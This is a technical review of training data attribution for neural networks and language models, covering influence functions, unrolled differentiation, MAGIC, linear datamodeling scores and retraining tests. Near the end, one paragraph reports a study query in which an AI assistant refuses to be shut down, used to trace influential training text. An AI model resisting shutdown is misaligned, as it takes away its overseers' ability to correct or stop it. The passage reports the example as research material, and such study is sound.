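In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat each trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the training set. They predict how removing an example changes that distribution, rather than the result of a particular run. To do this, they train several models with different seeds, estimate how the removal would change each model's output, and add that change to the output. The adjusted outputs approximate the outputs of models trained without the example.

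The memory perturbation equation also describes a change in a distribution over parameters, but in Nickl and colleagues' experiments that distribution is a single Gaussian around one trained network. Runs with different seeds can end in different minima, so the prediction variance v does not measure how much their predictions differ.

Comparing the two distributions only by their averages can miss a large effect. If half the runs give an output of 2 and half give 4, and removing an example changes these to 1 and 5, the average is still 3 although every output has moved by 1. The Wasserstein distance would detect this change, since it measures how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In a synthetic regression with one input, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point had the largest Wasserstein effect; it barely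 shifted the average but made the predictions much more variable.

An earlier version of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* ranks random subsets of the training data by average effect, Wasserstein distance and change in variance, for a small network on MNIST and another that predicts the strength of concrete. The top tenth by average effect and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 54% of their subsets on MNIST and 47% on the concrete data. For average effect and change in variance, the overlaps were 11% and 8%, about what chance would give, so the subsets that most affect a typical run are mostly not the ones that most affect how much runs differ.

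The revised version of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also tests whether averaging over seeds helps in choosing data to delete. It uses influence functions to select the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal should lower a vision transformer's validation loss the most. Removing images chosen separately for each seed improved test accuracy, and removing those chosen by their average score over ten seeds improved it more. Averaging also cancels errors in the influence estimates, so the result doesn't show that the best images to delete are the same for every seed. The average is still the sensible target when choosing data for a future run, because no one knows in advance how that run will turn out.

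The paper argues that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test. Its evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which averaging over hundreds of seeds raised the correlation to nearly 90%. That is close to the highest correlation possible with that much averaging when the noise is eight times the size of the signal. However, the experiment used a small network on the concrete data, and its estimates came from differentiating through training (see below), which takes more computation than an influence function.

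### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 runs

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a language model in *LoRIF*. LoRIF is an influence function for large models that saves disk space by projecting each example's gradient at each layer onto a smaller matrix, then storing that matrix as a product of two thin ones. Its main competitor, LoGRA, stores the whole projected matrix, so it needs a smaller projection to fit in the same space.

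For the test, they trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. Before computing any scores, they chose 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models with a different chosen sequence left out of each, 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and batches, except that the batch with the missing sequence had seven sequences instead of eight. They measured the change in loss on 487 queries and averaged both the changes and the influence scores over the seeds.

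For each query, they ranked the 50 removed sequences by measured effect and by score.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385–0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353–0.377 |

This is better evidence about individual examples than most of the earlier tests provide, because the sequences were sampled at random rather than chosen for their high scores, and pairing and averaging removed much of the noise. A correlation of 0.4 is clearly above chance but too low to identify the most influential sequence reliably. Noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds may have lowered the correlation. Comparing the effects measured with 25 of the seeds to those measured with the other 25 would show by how much.

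The intervals are also too narrow. They come from resampling the queries, but all 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences, and removing a different 50 might have given a noticeably different result. The small training set also made the test easier, because each sequence was about 0.1% of the data. In the full corpus of 232,585 sequences, each would be about 0.0004%.

### The linear datamodeling score

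Removing many examples at once also makes the effect easier to see above the noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which many recent papers use to test attribution methods, relies on this. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) computes it by drawing 100 equally sized random subsets of the training data and training models on each with 5 to 100 seeds. The measured result for a subset is the average output of its models on a query. The predicted result is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the 100 predicted and 100 measured results, averaged over many queries.

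The LDS is named after datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced in 2022. They trained many models on random subsets and fitted a formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. In a linear datamodel, each example's score is the fixed amount it adds to the prediction. The disadvantage is having to train so many models. TRAK, published in 2023 by an overlapping group, computes its scores from gradients instead. It randomly projects the gradients onto a much smaller space, where inverting the approximate Hessian is practical, and averages over a few models. The TRAK paper also introduced the LDS as a test.

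A high LDS doesn't guarantee good estimates for single examples. Suppose the effects of 10,000 examples simply add up. Ten of them each raise or lower the query's loss by 1, and the other 9,990 each raise or lower it by 0.01. Estimates that are right for the ten but have random signs for the rest would still have a correlation of about 0.91 with the measured results for random subsets, which is an excellent score.

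Like any rank correlation, the LDS also ignores the size of the estimates. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* notes that influence functions based on K-FAC often correlate well with retraining but are wrong in scale by a large factor. Because the subsets are all the same size, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the LDS either. A method could therefore score every example as helpful when half are harmful, without lowering its LDS.

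Finally, the subsets often contain only half the data, which affects the evaluation of examples that can replace each other, like the two similar dog breeds in the transfer-learning example. For two identical photographs, a method that gives both a high score can have a better LDS than one that correctly estimates a leave-one-out effect of zero for each.

Li and colleagues report an LDS of 0.343 for LoRIF and 0.312 for LoGRA on the full corpus, which ranks the two methods the same way as their leave-one-out test. This agreement is reassuring, but with only two methods it would occur half the time by chance.

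### Differentiating through the training run

The other response to seed noise is to fix the seed, the data order and every other random choice. The weights given to the training examples then determine the final parameters, and one can differentiate the parameters with respect to those weights. This is called unrolled differentiation because it treats the whole training run as one long formula.

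Suppose the weight of example i falls from 1 to 1 − ε throughout training, and let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters θₜ change with ε. The starting parameters don't depend on the data, so r₀ = 0. Differentiating a step of SGD with learning rate η gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgᵢ(θₜ).

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term appears only if the batch contains example i, and it accounts for the example's missing contribution to the parameter update. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which training shrinks in directions where the loss curves upward and amplifies where the curvature is negative. After the last step, r estimates the effect of removing the example.

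We can try this on the four points from the linear regression example. We start from a slope of zero, use all the points in every step with a learning rate of 0.01, and estimate how the slope would differ if we had never trained on (4,8).

| Steps | True change | Unrolled estimate | H⁻¹g at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.320 | −0.320 | −0.821 |
| 2 | −0.522 | −0.470 | −0.650 |
| 5 | −0.746 | −0.502 | −0.386 |
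| 10 | −0.711 | −0.341 | −0.272 |
| 50 | −0.534 | −0.249 | −0.249 |

The unrolled estimate is exact after one step, while the influence formula's estimate is far too large because it assumes training has finished. By step 50 the two estimates agree, but both are less than half the true change, like the earlier first-order estimate for (4,8). Unrolling therefore corrects for incomplete training but not for the error from extrapolating linearly to full removal.

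The agreement at the end is an instance of a theorem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. If SGD converges to a local minimum with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The usual derivation assumes a convex loss, but this theorem allows the loss to have many minima. It still assumes that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions and that the nonzero curvatures are bounded away from zero. If training ends at a saddle point instead, the derivative diverges.

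This explains how influence functions can help predict a distribution. Each trained model has its own minimum, and the influence function estimates how that minimum moves when the example is removed. Applying it to models trained from many seeds gives approximate draws from the distribution of models trained without the example. A second theorem supports the same use for models concentrated at the lowest values of the loss. On the concrete data, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions had little effect. But training of many large networks stops long before this limit, so their results may be closer to the middle rows of the table.

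### SOURCE

A version of unrolling that works backwards from the query needs the parameters from every training step, which is too much to store for a large model. Bae and colleagues propose an approximation called SOURCE, which divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature keep the same distribution within each one. In their experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints.

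The recursion shows why this helps. If the gradient g and the curvature h in some direction stay constant for K steps, the contributions form a geometric series with the sum

g × (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the sum in a direction with curvature 1 is g, the same as the influence function gives. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001, the sum is 95g, while the influence function gives 1,000g because it assumes that the parameters have had time to move all the way along that direction. TracIn gives 100g in both directions, which is about right for the nearly flat direction but 100 times too large for the one with curvature 1.

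Because SOURCE divides training into segments, it can also handle training in stages, such as general pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It can estimate how much of an example's early effect survives the later stage, whereas an ordinary influence function treats the final parameters as a minimum for all the data together. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages.

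### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly instead. The recursion for rₜ follows one training example forward and gives its effect on every query. MAGIC works backwards from one query and gives the effect of every training example. It begins with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters, which we can call Δ. For plain SGD, it then does two things at each step, from the last to the first:

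1. For every example i in the batch, add ηΔ·gᵢ(θₜ) to its score.
2. Replace Δ with (I − ηHₜ)Δ.

A positive total means removing the example should raise the query's loss. TracIn has the same first step but replaces Δ with the query's gradient at that point in training, so it doesn't account for how later training changes the example's effect.

MAGIC saves only a few training states and recomputes the rest when it needs them. For a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T training steps and memory for about log T states. If the logarithm is base 2, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 11,000 steps of computation per query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that each query needs its own backward pass, although that one pass gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data. By the same formula, scoring the 487 queries in the LoRIF test for one seed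 would take about 1.8 million steps, nearly twice as many as all 2,550 training runs combined.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's scores by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted roughly how large the effects of removing the data would be.

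The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because it differentiates the same run that the test repeats. The older methods estimate average effects over seeds, so they cannot predict changes peculiar to one run. MAGIC's approach is the right one for explaining an existing model, if the training run was recorded in enough detail to replay. To estimate the average over seeds, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores from several seeds, which multiplies the computation again.

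MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative much, but standard training often isn't smooth. Removing an example can lead a run to a different minimum even with the same seed, which is one reason *Distributional Training Data Attribution* favors predicting distributions.

### Testing MAGIC while a model learns arithmetic

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and lines of code. The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, and were tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply. MAGIC gave one score to each block of 512 tokens (word fragments and digits).

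Applying MAGIC to a whole run failed for a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps. Δ grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, while a 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 10³⁸. As a result, about 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of Δ fixed the overflow but didn't make the predictions reliable. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which was indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets.

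The method worked much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, they started from four checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and scored only those steps. They then removed 1% of the blocks in 48 different ways and retrained from the same checkpoint each time. The median LDS was 0.99 for three of the stretches and 0.86 for the fourth, which began when the model was first solving a few test problems. Multiplying the gradients at the starting checkpoint, with no unrolling, gave an LDS near zero in the stretches where they tried it.

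Whether the scores were valid depended on the training recipe. The table shows results for the 86-million-parameter model.

| Setting | LDS |
|---|---|
| 100 steps, 256 blocks per step | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 steps, 256 blocks per step | 0.28 |
| 400 steps, 256 blocks per step | −0.08 |
| 64 blocks per step | 0.08 |
| 512 blocks per step | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Muon optimiser instead of AdamW | 0.84 |
| No damping | Scores not finite |
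| Damping of 0.000001 | 0.96 |

Longer stretches gave worse predictions, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the learning rate and number of steps govern the error of related methods. The effect of batch size is less clear because the stretches with smaller batches also had more steps, while those with batches of 512 blocks had only 25 steps. "Damping" here means a constant inside the square root that AdamW divides by, not one added to the Hessian. Without it, the derivative of the square root becomes very large when a parameter's gradients are close to zero. But a damping of 0.0001 or more stopped the model from learning the arithmetic at all. Making a model's scores valid may therefore require changing how it trains, which can ruin the model.

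The scores also did not transfer to other runs. Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks while changing only the batch size, optimiser or damping, and the block rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. A score can therefore be very accurate for one run but almost useless for predicting which blocks would matter in the next, even with the same data.

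Results for whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among both the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks, usually at more than twice their share of the data. Lee and colleagues then deleted each format in turn and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds. With a random eighth of the blocks deleted, the model solved 148 of the 200 test problems on average. It solved 126 without isolated facts and none without worked examples. The other two arithmetic formats mattered less, as expected from the scores. However, the test problems were in the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed those examples to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

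## How an example's influence changes during training

A language model often trains on an example only once, so the example's effect on the final model can depend on when that happened and on the training that followed. The influence formula does not account for this order because it uses gradients and curvature at the final parameters. Two passages with the same gradient there get the same score, even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end.

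One can instead leave the example out of a single step and keep the data for all other steps the same, as Deng and colleagues did in their tests of AdamW estimates. They call the resulting change the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Hara and colleagues introduced this kind of removal for SGD, and Wang and colleagues later emphasised that an example's effect can vary over training.

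### Replacing one row of one batch

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured something very close to this effect by retraining. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch 32 times, each time on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per step. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one row at step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak.

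The new row contained a 194-token passage inside a fixed context. The passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on the Beatles' 1964 tour; a similar account of an invented Beatles pianist; or random keyboard characters. The experiment used eight seeds, giving eight runs for each passage and eight unaltered runs, called twins.

Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, and training was deterministic. Speck and Shepard confirmed that the four models for each seed were bit-for-bit identical just before step 200. Every later difference between them therefore comes from the replaced row.

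Two altered models with the same seed differ only in the passage they trained on, while an altered model and its twin also differ in the other 830 tokens of the row. To isolate the effect of the passage, Speck and Shepard therefore tested both the drummer and pianist passages on the model that had trained on the drummer passage and on the model that had trained on the pianist passage.

This choice made a large difference. At the end of training, one set of altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) on a passage they had never trained on, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Comparing them with their twins could have made this general drift look like memory of a passage. But comparing altered models with each other also cancels out anything both passages teach, such as how people write about 1960s pop musicians.

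### Fifty steps later and at the end

The next table shows how much lower the loss on a passage was for the model that had trained on it, in nats per token. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect, the true effect size that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end | Minimum detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
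| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the model that had trained on a passage predicted it better in all eight seeds. An advantage of 0.04 nats means that the model gives each token about 4% more probability on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect an advantage for either passage.

The evidence that the effect faded is much stronger for the pianist than for the drummer. For the pianist, an advantage of the original size would have been well above the detectable minimum. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.009 to 0.028 for the final advantage, so some of the effect may remain, but not all of it. For the drummer, the detectable minimum is nearly twice the original advantage of 0.044. The interval runs from about −0.067 to 0.048, which includes that original value, so this comparison can't show that the effect faded.

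A passage's effect could fade because, in the recursion for unrolled differentiation, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. If ηh is 0.001, about 95% of the displacement remains after 50 steps and less than 0.01% after 9,300. Speck and Shepard did not test this explanation.

An example that the model learned and then forgot could therefore correctly have a score near zero at the final checkpoint. That score is suitable for explaining the final model's predictions, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model had ever learned the example, or whether an earlier released checkpoint retained it.

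Speck and Shepard did not test any influence estimator, so it is unknown whether one would have given the passages high scores at step 249 and low scores at the end. The final effect of a row used at step 200 is probably hard to estimate, because the estimates Deng and colleagues tested were less accurate when more steps remained. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining, and its Spearman correlation with the size of the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. This error estimate could help people decide which early examples to test by retraining.

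### Parameter distance and behaviour

Speck and Shepard also measured how far replacing the row moved the model, using the straight-line distance between two models' final parameters and the loss barrier between them. To find the barrier, they mixed the two sets of parameters in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a straight line between the losses of the two unmixed models. If it is small, the models lie in the same broad valley of the loss.

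| Models compared | Distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model and its twin | 235 | 0.148 |
| Two twins with different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |
| First row as a share of the second | 44.1% | 3.0% |

Replacing one row out of about 2.4 million moved the parameters almost half as far as changing the seed did, but produced a tiny barrier by comparison. Speck and Shepard conclude that parameter distance greatly exaggerates how much the model's function changed.

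The conclusion is right, but the barrier doesn't measure behaviour directly either. Reordering a network's hidden units can produce both a large distance and a large barrier without changing any of its predictions. Speck and Shepard call the roughly 15-fold gap between the two percentages a lower bound, because matching the units of models with different seeds would reduce the distance between them. But matching would probably reduce the barrier as well, so the gap could grow or shrink.

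The change in distance over time is more convincing. For the pianist passage, the distance between the altered model and its twin was 1.4 after 50 steps, 220 at step 5,049 and 237 at the end. It kept growing while the advantage on the passage faded. Random characters also moved the parameters about as far as either account of a musician did. The final distance shows that something changed early in the run, but not what the model learned from it. Speck and Shepard warn against using distance to check whether a model has unlearned some of its training data.

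The difference in training loss between an altered model and its twin also changed during training. It averaged about 0.00007 nats at step 210, ten steps after the replacement, rose to about 0.01 by step 300, and ended near 0.0015. Measuring only at step 210 would have underestimated the peak by a factor of more than 100.

These results come from one model size, one corpus, one injection step and one pair of fluent passages. Speck and Shepard had planned mainly to test whether the real and invented accounts produced different barriers. The difference was 0.007, well below the detectable minimum of 0.032. They added the passage scores after seeing that result, so these scores are exploratory. They kept no checkpoints between steps 299 and 5,049, so it is unclear how quickly the passage effect faded.

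### Influence as a covariance of losses

Following an example's influence over time requires a score that makes sense before training has finished. The memory perturbation equation provides one, using the optimiser's own posterior. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, propose another that needs neither a Hessian nor a Gaussian posterior. It works at any checkpoint θˢ and uses the distribution

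p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²),

where L is the training loss. The second term keeps θ near the checkpoint, and a larger γ keeps it closer.

Reducing the weight of example i by ε multiplies this distribution by exp(εℓᵢ(θ)), so parameters that fit the example badly become more likely. For small ε, the query's average loss rises by ε times the covariance of the two losses. Extrapolating to full removal gives

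change in the query's average loss ≈ Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_q).

If small parameter changes that make a model worse on one terrier photograph also tend to make it worse on another, the covariance is positive, and training on either photograph helps the model with the other. Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign, as Koh and Liang do.

If the distribution is roughly Gaussian and both losses are nearly linear around the checkpoint, the covariance becomes g_qᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹gᵢ, which is the influence function with damping γ.

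The covariance also includes the effect of curvature in the two losses, but it is still a first-order estimate of removal. In the four-point regression with γ = 0 and a query at x = 5 with label 10, the covariance for the point (4,8) is 3.13, while the influence function gives 2.90. Removing the point raises the query's average loss under the posterior by 10.25, so the covariance is slightly closer but still less than a third of the true change.

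### Sampling and cost

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the parameters by

−(s/2)(gradient of L + γ(θ − θˢ)) + noise with variance s,

where s is the step size and a random batch provides the gradient. After each step, they record the loss on every training example and query of interest. They repeat this for a few hundred or a few thousand draws, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariances from the recorded losses.

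They also rescale the gradient of L. In their main image test, they scaled it as if the training set had 200 images instead of 47,500, and set γ to 10,000. These settings damp the Gaussian approximation strongly, because γ outweighs the curvature of the average training loss in any direction where that curvature is below 50. The scores may still rank images well, but their size does not estimate the effect of removing one image from the full training set.

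The covariance method's computation grows with the number of draws times the number of examples and queries. EK-FAC takes a lot of computation to set up but can then score many queries. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia language model compared, the covariance method was about 100 times faster, but that test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus with the covariance method would require running the model on all of it for every draw.

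The covariance method is most useful for individual tokens. The model already computes a separate loss for every token, so the same draws give the influence of every training token on every query token. In conference slides, Kreer and colleagues give the current limits as about 50 million tokens and models of about three billion parameters.

### Comparison with retraining

For the image test, Kreer and colleagues retrained a ResNet-9 on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeated the whole experiment with five seeds. The covariance method and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS), and both did better than TRAK and a plain product of gradients. The covariance method was slightly ahead on small training sets and slightly behind on large ones. The paper gives these results only as plots.

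The scores varied substantially between seeds, although they mostly rose and fell together across methods. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effects of individual examples. Noise between training runs could also be responsible.

Two details make the results harder to interpret. The model they scored had trained for eight passes over the data, but the retrained models had trained for only one, so the test compares two different stages of training. For each subset, their LDS formula also ranks the test images by predicted and actual loss, whereas the usual formula ranks the subsets for each test image. A method could therefore raise its score by identifying which images are hard, without predicting how a change in the training data affects any of them.

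The results for text were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The covariance method had an LDS of 0.110, even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the product of gradients. The researchers attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. For now, the method's results on language models can suggest patterns to investigate, but they are weak evidence of what retraining would do.

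### Influence that changes sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use these covariances to study how influence changes as a network learns. Their theory concerns a posterior that moves from one kind of solution, U, to another, V. If π is the probability of U, the covariance of two losses is

(average covariance within U and V) + π(1 − π) × (difference in ℓᵢ) × (difference in ℓ_q),

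where each difference is between the average loss under U and under V.

Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.2, and moving from U to V lowers one loss by 1 and the other by 2. When π is 0.99, the total covariance is −0.18, so the training example appears harmful. Halfway through the transition, the total is 0.3, so the example appears helpful. The total is negative again once V dominates. The peak is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

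An ordinary training run follows a single path and doesn't hold a mixture of solutions, so the theory may not apply to it. Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge this gap and test the predictions on a tiny network that learns the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

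Early in training, the dog example helped with the sparrow because both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network was learning how mammals differ from birds. Lee, Smith and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. The leave-one-out effects had peaks and sign changes similar to those the covariance method estimated. However, they show the covariance method with the settings that best matched the leave-one-out results, which makes the agreement less impressive. An analytical derivation and ordinary damped influence functions also gave changing influence, so the sign changes aren't specific to the covariance method.

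In this network, a score computed at the end of training would miss almost all of the influence the objects have on one another. Each object has its own input, and the network is large enough to fit all eight exactly, so with enough training it learns the sparrow whether or not the dog is in the training set. Removing the dog only changes how quickly the network learns the sparrow.

They also removed the dog for only 100 passes over the data at a time. The effect on the cat's loss was greatest when the removal coincided with a peak in the estimated influence. But they measured that loss only while the dog was missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing had a lasting effect.

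### Stages in language models

Lee, Smith and colleagues measured influence between kinds of tokens in Pythia models. One kind is a token that completes a repeat of a pair from earlier in the text. Models learn to predict these tokens using induction heads, parts of the network that find what followed the current token when it last appeared. The influence among these tokens began to strengthen after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. The influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign during training. The researchers did not check these estimates by retraining.

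A related experiment on a transformer with three million parameters quadrupled the weight of the induction tokens for 500 steps, starting at different points in a 15,000-step run, with the same starting parameters and data order each time. Increasing the weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Increasing it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner. The covariance estimates from the unaltered run indicated which periods would help. This is good evidence that timing matters, but the experiment appears to have used only one seed, and the exact periods could differ in another run.

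The experiment also shows that early data can have lasting effects. The single row in Speck and Shepard's study was a far smaller intervention than 500 steps of extra weight on a common pattern, so the fading of its influence is weak evidence about whole categories of data.

Lee and colleagues studied models learning arithmetic, using scores that predicted the effects of retraining over short stretches. Before the model could solve any test problems, worked examples were the most over-represented type among the highest-scoring helpful blocks. Isolated facts made up their largest share of these blocks while the model was learning the skill. Web text had less than a quarter of its expected share until the model had nearly mastered the problems. These results come from one training run, but they fit the idea that the most influential kind of data changes as a model learns.

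An influence score computed over one stretch of training doesn't measure how earlier data prepared the model for that stretch. In another experiment, a model first trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems after 800 steps of arithmetic training, while one first trained on web text solved 26. Scores computed only over those 800 steps could not attribute any of that difference to the code.

For choosing training data, estimating an example's effect only a few steps ahead may still be enough. Deng and colleagues compared choosing examples this way during training with choosing them by their estimated effect on the final model. They found that the short-term estimates often worked as well or better, and attribute this to errors that build up in estimates over many steps.

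### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use a measure that doesn't require a query. They define a batch's influence as how much its training step reduces the squared distance to the final parameters θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖².

The method divides each batch's score among its examples according to their gradients. A positive score means that the example's gradient step moves the model towards its final state.

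They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia and related models, with up to 12 billion parameters. Each run has only 154 public checkpoints, so they treated all the examples between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the earlier one. They checked this approximation on a 70-million-parameter model by retraining three 1,000-step stretches and saving every step. The approximate and exact scores had a correlation of 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. This check measures only the effect of the missing steps and doesn't compare the scores with the effects of removing data. The scores also assume SGD, although the models were trained with an adaptive optimiser.

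In the first half of training, texts about science and computing made up a large share of the lowest-scoring 5% of examples. Later, books and literature became more common in that group, while science and computing became more common among the highest-scoring 5%. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and seeds.

For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score peaked at around 40,000 of the 143,000 steps and then fell. Some of this fall results from how the score is defined. If a parameter starts at 0 and ends at 10, moving from 0 to 1 reduces the squared distance to its final value by 19, while moving from 9 to 10 reduces it by 1. The shift between subjects is more informative because it compares examples from the same period of training.

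Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that parameter distance doesn't directly measure behaviour, and Speck and Shepard's experiment shows how much the two can differ. When Nishida and colleagues used the loss on particular kinds of text instead, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. They suggest that their results support the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining, but they did not train models on different mixtures to test this.

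Their measure also can't replace a score computed at the final checkpoint, because the distance left to cover there is zero. It depends on the choice of endpoint too. Using step 140,000 instead of the last checkpoint left the rankings almost unchanged (Spearman correlation 0.997), but much earlier endpoints changed them markedly. The same examples could therefore have received quite different scores for the same steps if training had stopped much earlier.

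## Attribution tests on language-model pretraining data

A language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its training examples have no class labels, so researchers cannot delete a ready-made group such as "shirt". To find the text from which the model learned a grammar rule or a fact, they must first decide what such text would look like and then search the corpus for it.

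Pretraining corpora are also too large for leave-one-out retraining. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. The model went through the text twice, and many language models go through theirs only about once. With so little repetition, a passage's effect may depend on when the model trained on it, and may fade, as in Speck and Shepard's experiment with a single replaced row.

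Large corpora also contain many duplicate sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues took 341 million sentences from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and kept only the first copy of each, which left 163 million. Much of the repetition was boilerplate from patents and government filings. As with duplicate photographs, deleting one copy of such a sentence usually changes the model very little.

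### Compressing the gradients

The gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing a gradient for every passage in C4 would take about 12 million terabytes.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues became the first to apply influence functions to very large language models. To avoid storing training gradients, they computed H⁻¹g_q for dozens of queries and kept compressed versions in memory. They then went through the training text, computed each sequence's gradient, multiplied it by every stored query vector and discarded it. Each new batch of queries needs another pass, so they searched only a fraction of the corpus.

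One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked sequences included a scene from a novel about a lonely ship's computer and one about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that a sequence had almost no influence if the phrases related to the query's answer came before those related to its prompt. They based both findings on influence scores and did not confirm them by retraining.

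The alternative is to store a much smaller version of every training gradient. Multiplying the gradients by a suitable matrix of random numbers shortens them while roughly preserving their dot products. Because a layer's gradient is a matrix, multiplying it by a thin random matrix on each side takes less memory than using a single large one. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this can shrink the gradient from 2.4 million numbers to 4,096, stored as a 64 × 64 matrix. The compressed gradients can be reused for any number of queries.

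Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers per passage, which took 87 terabytes for C4. A plain random projection of that size adds an error of about 0.004 to the cosine similarity of two gradients. The largest of 365 million such errors would be around 0.023, so passages with a true similarity below that can be outranked by passages that score highly by chance. Scores for the largest model were still improving with projection size when memory ran out.

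Reading the stored gradients is slow too. In one test by Li and colleagues, it took 96% of the time spent answering queries with LoGRA. LoRIF's smaller files and less demanding approximation of the curvature cut the total time from 211 seconds to 7 for 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters, but the data were 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than a pretraining corpus.

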